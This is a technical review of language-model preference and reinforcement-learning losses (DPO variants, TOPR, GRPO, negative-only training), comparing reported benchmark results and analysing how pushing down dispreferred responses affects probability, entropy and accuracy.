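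In the paper's main comparison, which uses the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, GAW-PO scored 41.99 and DPO 41.02. But GAW-PO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and DPO $2 \times 10^{-6}$, so some of the one-point gain may come from the larger steps. The comparison across values of $\beta$ is fairer because both methods used $10^{-5}$. They performed similarly when $\beta$ was large. DPO was best at around 0.02 and got worse quickly below that, whereas GAW-PO kept improving down to 0.002, where it exceeded DPO's best score.

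GAW-PO requires the most computation of these remedies. Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a full training run, even though the gradients covered only a low-rank adapter (a small set of added parameters). A developer can reuse the weights for later runs on the same data, but they reflect the starting model's gradients, and the gradients change during training.

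### What a stable preferred response leaves unprotected

Keeping the preferred response likely may not protect the model's other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tested this by training Qwen3.5-4B with DPO plus a supervised term. The loss used log-probabilities averaged per token, with $\beta = 0.5$ and a supervised weight of 0.5. The 549 training pairs concerned company filings. In 378, the preferred response was a long analytical answer and the dispreferred one was a shorter version without figures, dates or section references. The other 171 contrasted a correct call to a software tool with a call to the wrong tool.

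The likelihood of the preferred responses barely changed. Their average log-ratio stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 per token at every checkpoint, while that of the dispreferred responses fell to about −14. At least 96% of the margin therefore came from making the dispreferred responses less likely. These figures come from the 4-bit version of the model used in training. When applied to the original weights, the same trained adapters produced less than half the margin, but the likelihood of the preferred responses again ended close to where it started.

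Yuan tested three skills with 160 questions each and repeated the training with eight random seeds, having fixed the analysis in advance.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

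Accuracy on the sorting task fell in every run, to between 49% and 77%. Some errors were invented categories, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", but by the end most were valid categories that didn't fit the query. The log-probability of the correct answers also fell, by 0.15 per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for sorting. The supervised term kept the preferred responses in the training data likely, but it didn't do the same for correct answers to other kinds of question.

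A cap on the margin might not have helped much. Sorting accuracy had already fallen to 82% when the scaled margin was about 1, and to 59% at about 3. It recovered slightly as the margin grew to almost 7. IPO and similar losses would have to stop the margin from growing very early to prevent this drop in accuracy.

The study has no run without the supervised term, so it can't show whether the downward push caused the drop in performance. The supervised term could plausibly have caused it, because it trained the model mostly on long prose, while the sorting task requires a bare label. Its weight on the preferred response was twice that of the preference loss at the start, and about 1,100 times as large at a scaled margin of 7. The size of the drop might also be specific to this setting, with one small model, a narrow dataset and dispreferred responses that were easy to recognise.

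### Do the modified losses beat plain DPO?

The benchmark gains reported for DPO-Shift, gating and GAW-PO, and SquaredPO's parity with DPO, come from the methods' own developers, who also chose the baselines' settings. Li (2026) tested DPO-Positive independently in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 of its variants, using the same code and data for each. The preference pairs were the model's own answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the score was accuracy on that benchmark's test problems, averaged over five runs.

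ORPO scored highest at 53.89%, followed by DPO-Positive at 53.62%, while DPO scored 49.76%. DPO-Positive's 3.85-point lead over DPO had a p-value of 0.019, but Li required a p-value below about 0.0026 because there were 19 comparisons. No variant beat DPO by that standard. Only SimPO, which uses length-normalised log-probabilities and no reference model, differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

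The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Given the paper's reported spread between runs, DPO-Positive would have needed to lead by about 5.7 points to pass the corrected threshold. The test could therefore easily miss a gain of 3 or 4 points, which many developers would want. Li states that five runs were enough to detect differences of one point, but DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27.

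A software fault also kept the random seed from reaching the component that orders the training data, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs. These identical losses are hard to reconcile with the variation in the methods' reported accuracies. After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. IPO scored 52.24% (standard deviation 0.22) and DPO scored 49.08% (standard deviation 0.61), so at least one variant probably had a real advantage in this setting.

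ORPO and DPO-Positive both put extra weight on the preferred response. They top the ranking, which fits Razin and colleagues' expectation that displacement does the most harm in mathematics. But this pattern was noticed after the results were known, and the comparison used each method's default settings.

The ranking also depends on the size of the model. With 7 billion parameters and low-rank adapters, SimPO went from last to first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO with 83.9% and IPO with 81.4%. Li didn't test DPO-Positive at that size. The 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a benchmark of harder, competition-level problems.

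*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026) reports another controlled comparison on instruction following and mathematics, using several language models. The comparison gave all the losses the same tuning parameter and separated supervised training from preference training in methods that normally combine them. The exact score each loss assigns to a response was not the main source of the differences between methods. This supports Li's general view that differences in training recipes explain much of the published gains, and is a reason to discount a one-point advantage like GAW-PO's at $\beta = 0.1$. It is less relevant to GAW-PO's results at very small $\beta$, where DPO failed almost completely.

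## Does it matter where the dispreferred responses come from?

A developer can limit the side effects of making a response less likely by changing the loss, or by keeping an ordinary loss and choosing different dispreferred responses. Depending on the dataset, these responses come from the model being trained, from older models, or from people. The gradient formula is the same in each case, but the gradient's effect depends on how likely the current model is to write the response.

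### Errors the model makes and errors it doesn't

Lowering a response's probability directly improves the model's answers only if the model sometimes gives that response. Suppose a bad response has probability $p$ and a reward of 0, while every other response has a reward of 1. Removing the bad response raises the average reward from $1-p$ to 1. This prevents 30 bad answers in 100 when $p = 0.3$, but only one in 100,000 when $p = 0.00001$.

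The side effects are also worse when the dispreferred response is already rare. Because of the squeezing effect, pushing it down mostly moves probability among responses that the training step didn't target.

Training on a response the model never writes can still change what it does write, because the same parameters determine the probability of every response. In the *Olmo 3* experiment, DPO improved the model substantially even though the dispreferred responses came from a much weaker model. The calculation that gives each response its own logit leaves out this kind of generalisation.

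Fresh sampling also limits how far a response's probability falls, because a response that the model has stopped writing no longer appears in the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why REINFORCE can drive probabilities towards zero without limit on old samples but not on fresh ones.

### Training on pairs from the current model

Tajwar and colleagues tested on-policy versions of DPO and IPO, which keep the same loss but train on the current model's own responses. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and higher-scoring responses are paired as preferred with lower-scoring ones as dispreferred.

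The table gives the final result and the time to convergence in the R1 bandit and two of the length tasks, where 0 is the ideal length. The figures in brackets are presumably the spread between runs, though the paper doesn't define them.

| Task and measure | Offline DPO/IPO | On-policy DPO/IPO | PPO | On-policy RWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit R1: reward | 0.82 (0.04) | 0.92 (0.01) | 0.92 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.01) |
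| Bandit R1: hours of training | 1.7 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Min Length: average length | 1.0 (0.0) | 1.0 (0.0) | 20.5 (25.4) | 65.5 (36.7) |
| Min Length: hours of training | 1.3 | 0.4 | 4.84 | 15.5 |
| Skew Length: average length | 11.8 (14.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 15.8 (11.1) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| Skew Length: hours of training | 0.12 | 0.4 | 7.26 | 15.5 |

On Skew Length, the averages for offline DPO, PPO and RWR differ by much less than their spreads, so their order means little. Only on-policy DPO differs clearly from the others. Offline DPO stopped improving sooner, but at a worse length. In the bandit task, PPO matched on-policy IPO's reward but took almost eight times as long.

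Tajwar and colleagues conclude that fresh sampling and the negative gradient are complementary. Sampling determines which responses the model gets feedback on, and the negative gradient provides a stronger learning signal from each batch. The bandit scores fit this conclusion well. Offline IPO uses no fresh samples and scored 0.82, on-policy RWR uses no negative gradient and scored 0.88, and the two methods that use both each scored 0.92.

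The length tasks fit less well. PPO also combines on-policy sampling with a negative gradient, but on Min Length it did worse on average than offline DPO, so the choice of loss, or how well it was tuned, must matter too. Tajwar and colleagues warn that on-policy DPO won't always beat PPO. Their results for the combination come from the bandit and length tasks, not from real preference data.

They did test fresh sampling by itself on AlpacaFarm, using RWR and REINFORCE, and fresher samples led to higher gold reward. To control freshness, they varied how many responses the model generated before training on them. In the length tasks, PPO used 64 responses per update. If the model generated 256 at once, the last of the four updates used responses from a model three updates old. PPO learned faster with smaller, fresher batches on Min Length and Skew Length, but freshness made little difference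 on Mode Length, where the reference model already wrote responses of about the right length. RWR has no negative gradient, so its improvement on AlpacaFarm shows that fresh samples also help for reasons unrelated to negative gradients.

Training several times on the same batch did less harm. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to its clipping. On-policy best-of-N did better with two passes than with one, but too many passes made it worse.

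### Responses missing from the data

Offline DPO gets no feedback on responses outside its dataset, even if training makes them more likely. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three possible responses. The reference model produces the first two 50% of the time each and never produces the third. The dataset's only pair has the first as the preferred response and the second as the dispreferred one. A model that produces the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss, because the second has a probability of zero. PPO can't arrive at this model, because the KL penalty for producing the third response would be infinite.

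The example shows what the loss allows, which may differ from what training finds. With a separate logit for each response, the paired step does not change the third logit, so that response's probability would stay at zero. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained a small network with shared parameters on eight prompts and eight possible responses. For one response missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model used for PPO also overrated some missing responses, but the KL penalty limited the effect because it applies to whatever the policy generates.

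They then trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Evaluation models scored the results, measuring helpfulness relative to Beaver, an existing model.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general dataset | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| The same, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Further fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
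| The same, but DPO on the model's own responses, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| The same, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| Further fine-tuning on safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Bringing the model closer to the data raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 percentage points, and replacing the data with the model's own responses raised it further. The second change also replaced the dataset's labels with those of a learned reward model, so using the model's own responses may not explain all of the second gain. Iterative DPO eventually matched PPO on safety but remained much less helpful.

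Fresh samples helped less with code. CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems. After supervised fine-tuning, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of its test problems when allowed ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts. DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset reduced this to zero, and the model wrote many meaningless snippets. Iterative DPO reached 3.2% and PPO reached 22.4%, but PPO needed careful tuning. On APPS, another programming benchmark, untuned PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, compared with 38.6% for the supervised model and 44.4% for tuned PPO.

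Tajwar and colleagues see these results as support for their own, but recommend sampling from the current model because the reference model may rarely give the best responses. This concern is about coverage, the extent to which the data include the responses that matter. Kim, Bai and colleagues distinguish two gaps in coverage that offline DPO can't fill. The data may lack bad responses that the model often gives, or good responses that it should learn to give.

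Sampling from the model closes the first gap, because common errors soon appear in the data. It closes the second only gradually, if at all, because good responses that the model almost never writes will rarely appear in the samples. In the APPS experiments, the model often failed to produce any correct program, so Xu and colleagues had to take the preferred response from the dataset. Kim, Bai and colleagues recommend adding more high-quality responses and updating both the data and the reference model over several rounds.

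### Stale samples in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is meant to use responses sampled from the current model, but in practice they often come from a slightly older version. Generating text is slow, so developers generate responses while the model is training or reuse earlier ones.

With fresh data, centred rewards give positive and negative weights that cancel on average. *ASymPO* (2026) explains how stale data upsets this balance. It measures each response's contribution to the loss as its weight times its average negative log-probability per token. Suppose that a correct and a wrong answer have weights of 1 and −1, and that both averages were 0.5 when the model wrote them. If the averages are now 0.3 and 1.5, the wrong answer contributes five times as much to the loss as the correct one. The gradients differ less. For tokens at these averages, which correspond to probabilities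 of 0.74 and 0.22, the pushes on the tokens' own logits are about 0.26 and 0.78, so the downward push is three times as strong as the upward one. The imbalance grows as the wrong answer becomes less likely.

The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each response's update by the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$, where $\mu$ is the model that generated the response. On average, this gives the same gradient as fresh samples would. But the ratio is a product over all the tokens, so it varies enormously. If each of 200 tokens has become 2% more likely, the ratio is about 52.

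Le Roux and colleagues use the ratio only for wrong answers and never let it exceed 1. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, their method, TOPR, multiplies the usual update by

$$
w(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ \min\left(1, \; \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}
$$

Suppose an answer's log-probability has fallen by 3 since the model wrote it. If the answer is wrong, its weight is 0.05, because the model has mostly stopped giving it. If the answer is correct, it keeps its full weight so that training can make it likely again. The weight on wrong answers resembles the one in NPO but falls much faster. With $\beta = 0.1$, NPO's weight would still be 0.85 after the same drop.

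The asymmetry arises because only the downward push has no natural end point. Le Roux and colleagues prove that their objective is bounded if the weight on wrong answers can fall to zero, but unbounded if that weight has any positive minimum.

The TOPR experiments trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K and MATH without a KL penalty, using 16 or 32 of the model's own solutions to each problem. On GSM8K, the model trained with plain REINFORCE improved at first but then produced mostly degenerate text. PPO soon stopped improving because clipping removed most of the gradients. DPO did better than both but fell well short of TOPR. Training on correct answers alone was stable but substantially worse than TOPR, so the wrong answers were useful when their weights could shrink.

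The cap on the ratio matters less under ordinary settings. Importance sampling without the cap performed as well as TOPR until Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of wrong answers to 60% and loosened a limit on gradient size. Under those conditions, 31% of the uncapped version's solutions were bad by the end of training, compared with 12% for the original model. TOPR still improved on the original model.

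*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach and lowers the baseline, the number subtracted from each reward. If one of four old answers is correct, with a reward of 1, and the other three are wrong, with a reward of 0, subtracting the average reward gives weights of 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Lowering the baseline by 0.2 changes these weights to 0.95 and −0.05. Lowering it by 0.25 gives 1 and 0, which is supervised training on the correct answer.

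The baseline affects the average update when samples are old but not when they are fresh, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averages to zero only over the current model's responses. Arnal and colleagues prove that training improves the model when the baseline is no higher than the expected reward. They conclude that training can safely use both positive and negative signals from fresh data, but should put more emphasis on the positive ones when the data are old.

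*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows what the lower baseline adds. If $\delta$ is the amount by which the baseline falls, the loss for $K$ answers is the ordinary REINFORCE loss plus

$$
-\frac{\delta}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)
$$

This extra term trains the model to imitate all the old answers, including the wrong ones, so it partly offsets the training that makes wrong answers less likely. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets the term as a way to keep the model within the coverage of its data, and argues that failures sampled from a different model are not particularly worth learning from.

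Le Roux and colleagues object that lowering the baseline makes training more stable by discarding information. To guarantee stability in general, the baseline has to be as low as the lowest reward, and then no answer has a negative weight. TOPR instead weakens the push against each wrong answer only as the model becomes less likely to give it. This seems the better principle, but unlike lowering the baseline, it requires the probability that the older model assigned to each response.

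Some independent evidence supports the simpler method, Asymmetric REINFORCE. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), which proposes a rival method, compared it with GRPO in an off-policy setting on seven mathematics benchmarks. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%. Asymmetric REINFORCE was 9 points ahead on MATH500 and more than 5 ahead on GSM8K, but it was behind on the competition problems in AMC23 and both years of AIME.

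### Which half of the pair needs to be better?

The effect of training on a response depends on its quality relative to the responses it is compared with. Under the one-step rule of Kim, Bai and colleagues, the update to a response depends on the gap between its true chance of beating its opponents in the data and the chance implied by the model. At the start of training, the implied chance is 50% for every response. A mediocre response with a reward of 1 beats opponents with a reward of −1 in 88% of comparisons, so training makes it more likely. But it beats opponents with a reward of 2 in only 27% of comparisons, so training against them makes it less likely.

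Weak opponents also speed up the first steps of training. A good response with a reward of 2 starts with a gap of 0.23 against opponents with a reward of 1, and 0.45 against opponents with a reward of −1. But the gap closes once the model has learned how much better the good response is than the weak ones, and comparisons with weak opponents don't show how it compares with a decent one. Kim, Bai and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of DPO training, that the gradient is stronger when high-quality responses are more frequent. This supports improving the best responses in the data, not just widening the contrast between good and bad ones.

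The SafeRLHF experiments provide some evidence on real data. When Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, DPO's safety rate rose from 71.8% to 80.8% and its helpfulness from −1.62 to +2.46. The preferred response in such a pair is itself unsafe, and training makes it more likely. In pairs where both responses are safe, DPO makes an acceptable answer less likely. Removing these pairs as well raised the safety rate to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86. Without them, the model couldn't learn which safe answers were more helpful. Each filter removed both halves of a pair, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the preferred responses' quality from that of the dispreferred ones.

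Le Roux and colleagues varied the balance between correct and wrong answers more directly, though with TOPR rather than DPO. They trained on 50,000 answers, of which either 10% or 50% were correct, and used the baseline to change how much the correct ones counted. If $p$ is the share of correct answers and $c$ the baseline, the effective share is

$$
\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}
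$$

With $p = 0.5$, a baseline of 0.8 gives an effective share of correct answers of 10%, and a baseline of −1 gives 100%, which removes the wrong answers. Accuracy was highest at an effective share of about 10% to 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, and on GSM8K it dropped markedly above 50%. This seems to conflict with the recommendation of Arnal and colleagues to give positive rewards more weight, but the two methods handle stale wrong answers differently. TOPR's weights limit the harm from these answers, so a developer can include many of them, while Asymmetric REINFORCE has no such protection.

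The best balance of correct and wrong solutions also depends on how often the model succeeds. Le Roux and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. The technique worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where the model solved fewer problems and training needed all of its correct answers.

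## What do wrong answers teach when correctness can be checked?

When a program can check answers, as in much of mathematics, it can sort a model's responses into right and wrong without human judgement. Researchers can then train the model only to make right answers more likely or only to make wrong ones less likely, whereas DPO always does both. In several experiments, training only on wrong answers improved a model almost as much as training on both kinds, but mainly on tasks where the model already often succeeded.

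### How GRPO weights right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning on such tasks usually gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest. Every token of answer $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

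GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but does without the separate value network that PPO uses to estimate a baseline. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, show what the weights become when a share $p$ of the group is right:

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are right, each right answer has a weight of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight have the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that this is common. With eight answers to each problem, only 46.9% of the problems in one popular training set and 27.1% in another had both right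 and wrong answers.

A developer can switch off the downward push by setting the negative weights to zero, which leaves something close to online best-of-N. Setting the positive weights to zero leaves only the downward push.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in both ways on 7,500 problems from MATH. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and each answer received a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong.

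They measured the results by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ independent answers is right. To estimate it, they sampled $n = 256$ answers per problem, counted the $c$ right ones and averaged

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for large $k$ also depends on variety. A model that always solves half the problems and never the rest has a pass@k of 50% for every $k$. One that solves each problem a tenth of the time has a pass@1 of only 10%, but a pass@32 of 97%.

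| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

Negative-only training, which never directly reinforces right answers, came within a point of GRPO's accuracy on MATH and kept the base model's pass@256. Positive-only training also raised accuracy, but on MATH its pass@k was below the base model's from $k = 4$ onwards. The AIME figures at $k = 256$ are weaker evidence, because AIME has 30 problems and the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is only two problems. The GRPO and PPO runs also had a small KL penalty that the positive-only and negative-only runs lacked.

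The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length and solves 94.5% of MATH problems. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Its accuracy rose to 94.0% with negative-only training and 93.9% with GRPO, but did not improve with positive-only training. The model already had the ability in thinking mode, so training only had to bring it out in the other mode.

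Zhu and colleagues also trained on both right and wrong answers but gave right answers a tenth of their usual weight. On MATH, this matched PPO's accuracy of 76.6% and had a pass@256 of 96.7%. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) later tested the same weighting on three models and five benchmarks in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. It averaged 0.8 to 1.2 points more than DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, so the benefit seems real but modest.

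To explain why wrong answers are enough, Zhu and colleagues look at single tokens. If a token with probability $p_y$ appears in a wrong answer, their loss changes the logits in proportion to

$$-\,p_y(1 - p_y) \;\text{ for that token}, \qquad +\,p_y\,p_j \;\text{ for every other token } j$$

The probability of an almost certain token, such as a routine piece of grammar, hardly changes, because $1 - p_y$ is close to zero. The other tokens gain probability according to how likely they already were, so most of it goes to the model's next most likely choices. Once the model stops making a mistake, the updates against that mistake stop. Zhu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training refines the model's existing knowledge without ruling out alternatives.

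### Why doesn't the downward push destroy variety?

The formula alone doesn't support the last part of that conclusion. It has the same form as the formula behind the squeezing effect, in which the most likely of the other options gains probability at the expense of the rest. But the measured entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options, stayed near the base model's level under negative-only training. It dropped quickly under positive-only training, with GRPO and PPO in between.

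The explanation that follows is an inference from the formulas, except where it cites a measurement. Every answer is either right or wrong, so the two probabilities sum to one and

$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{right}) = -\nabla_\theta P(\text{wrong})$$

Zhu and colleagues' two losses, $-P(\text{right})$ and $P(\text{wrong})$, differ only by a constant, so with unlimited fresh samples the two kinds of training would take the same step. The measured difference must come from the limited number of samples or from practical details, such as clipping and several updates on one batch.

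Suppose a problem has one wrong answer with probability 0.5 and two right answers with probability 0.25 each. If the model samples the wrong answer, a downward step of size 1 lowers its logit by 0.5 and raises each right answer's logit by 0.25, so the right answers stay equally likely. If the model samples a right answer, an upward step of the same size raises that answer's logit by 0.75 and lowers the other right answer's by 0.25. Averaged over the two right answers, the upward step is the same as the downward one. But each upward step makes one right answer more likely than an equally good one, and so more likely to be sampled again.

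Positive-only training stays noisy after the model has mastered a problem. In Zhu and colleagues' positive-only runs, every right answer still had a weight of 1, so training kept pushing up whichever one the model sampled. These pushes cancel on average, but the model can still drift towards a single way of solving the problem. Negative-only training avoids this because it has no wrong answers left to push down, and GRPO avoids it because its weights are zero when the whole group is right.

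The effect of penalising an answer also depends on how likely the model was to give it. In the earlier example with four responses, pushing down A, at 0.60, flattens the distribution, while pushing down D, at 0.05, concentrates it. A model that samples its own answers mostly produces likely ones, and would sample A twelve times as often as D. Offline DPO instead pushes down every dispreferred response in its dataset equally often, including those the model would almost never write.

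Tang and colleagues' measurements support this part of the explanation. In wrong answers, multiplying the weight of the 20% most probable tokens by five raised entropy, while doing the same for the 20% least probable tokens lowered it.

Fresh sampling adds a further safeguard, since errors that have become rare drop out of the batches.

None of this guarantees that the model's right answers stay varied. Suppose A and C are right in the four-response example, and B and D are wrong. The average downward step raises A's logit by 0.18 and C's by only 0.03. C's log-probability then falls by about 0.04, even though training never penalised it. The average upward step has the same effect, so either method can make a right answer less likely if the model rarely gives it.

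### When the model rarely succeeds

Most of Zhu and colleagues' experiments used models that were already good at mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on logic puzzles, where the same kinds of model initially failed almost completely. It used SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles, and Operation, a set of tasks with newly defined mathematical operators.

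| Model and task | Before | Wrong answers only | Right answers only | Both (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

On SynLogic, negative-only training produced no gain, while positive-only training produced more than half the gain of training on both. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers alone is enough only if the model is already competent at the task, which they measure by its pass@k before training. Negative-only training also kept entropy higher on the logic tasks, but accuracy remained poor, so variety alone wasn't useful.

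Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B could complete the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, so Qwen's success in mathematics may have come from having seen the test problems. But Llama also improved on Operation, where Wu and colleagues found no sign of such contamination.

GRPO's weights suggest a reason for the failure on SynLogic. The gradients of all the model's answers average to zero, so if nearly all of the answers are wrong, the gradients of the wrong ones almost cancel. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the average negative-only step is about $p/(1-p)$ times the size of the average positive-only step. The two are equal at $p = 0.5$, but at $p = 0.01$ the negative-only step is 99 times smaller. When a model almost always fails, a few more examples of failure contain little information about how to succeed. This explanation is an inference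 and ignores that the weights come from small groups, but it also fits Llama's results on MATH500. Llama already solved about a third of those problems, and negative-only training did slightly better than positive-only, although Wu and colleagues class the pairing as a poor match between model and task.

Competence before training isn't the only condition, however. Tang and colleagues tested three models and found that using only one kind of answer was always worse than using both:

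- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either kind alone, but less than with both. Its pass@32 after negative-only training was merely comparable to DAPO's.
- Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on right answers only, learned to guess answers without working them out. Trained on wrong answers only, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, got worse with either kind alone.

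In their measurements, reinforcing right answers made responses shorter and penalizing wrong ones made them longer. Negative-only training scored lower than positive-only training on the training problems but higher on the validation problems, which suggests positive-only training overfits.

Mu and colleagues got a better result from negative-only training on the same distilled 7B model. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 barely changed, from 55.3% to 54.9%, while positive-only training lowered it to 49.2%. On four benchmarks unlike the training data, average accuracy rose from 59.8% to 64.7% with wrong answers alone, the same as with both right and wrong answers, and to 61.3% with right answers alone. The two groups used different training problems and different limits on response length. Tang and colleagues also made 16 updates on each batch of samples, so their later updates used answers sampled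 before the earlier ones had changed the model. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, but neither paper tests them.

Zhu and colleagues also report that negative-only training makes the model noticeably worse after hundreds of gradient steps. Their version with a small weight on right answers didn't have this problem. The negative-only updates evidently don't shrink fast enough to keep the model stable by themselves.

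### Are right answers enough?

If right answers are the more robust signal, a developer might drop the wrong ones. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that this reduced accuracy only slightly. Their method, RAFT++, repeatedly samples four answers to each problem and trains on the right ones, using PPO's probability ratio and clipping. They tuned the settings of every method they compared. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 56.1% with RAFT++ and 56.3% with GRPO. A smaller Llama model scored 27.6% with RAFT++ and 28.4% with GRPO.

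RAFT++ was ahead for roughly the first 100 to 200 iterations. Its entropy then fell quickly, and GRPO overtook it. This matches the loss of variety that Zhu and colleagues saw in positive-only training, and it suggests that a comparison stopped early would favour training on right answers alone.

Xiong and colleagues also found that training against some wrong answers does harm. Plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 scored only 53.9% on the Qwen model and 24.2% on the Llama model, below RAFT++ on both. In their ablations, most of GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE came from giving zero weight to prompts where every sampled answer was wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference. When the model can't solve a prompt, the updates against its wrong answers average to zero and add only noise, which would explain the harm. Zhu and colleagues' negative-only runs also included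 such prompts, but their base model already solved 63% of the MATH test problems, so few prompts would have had all eight answers wrong.

Very small models seem to need the wrong answers more than larger ones do. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed the negative weights from GRPO and trained on 1,800 grade-school problems. On five English mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 19.8% before training, 25.6% after GRPO and 17.0% after the positive-only version. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 37.3% after GRPO and 35.7% after the positive-only version, and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 20.1% and 19.8%. Only the smallest model's results support the paper's claim that negative feedback is essential.

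### Wrong answers that are almost right

GRPO gives every token of a wrong answer the same negative weight, even if the first nine steps are correct and only the tenth is wrong. The harm is limited when answers share exactly the same opening, because the weights in a group sum to zero. An opening step that appears in all eight answers of a group gets no net push. If two of the eight answers are right, a step that appears in one right answer and five wrong ones gets a net weight of −1.15, which is reasonable because it leads to success less often than average.

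As with DPO pairs, the pushes stop cancelling when a correct step follows different text in different answers. Deng and colleagues measured the effect in three models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For each question, they started from the same model, made a single GRPO update and recorded how the log-probability of the right answers changed.

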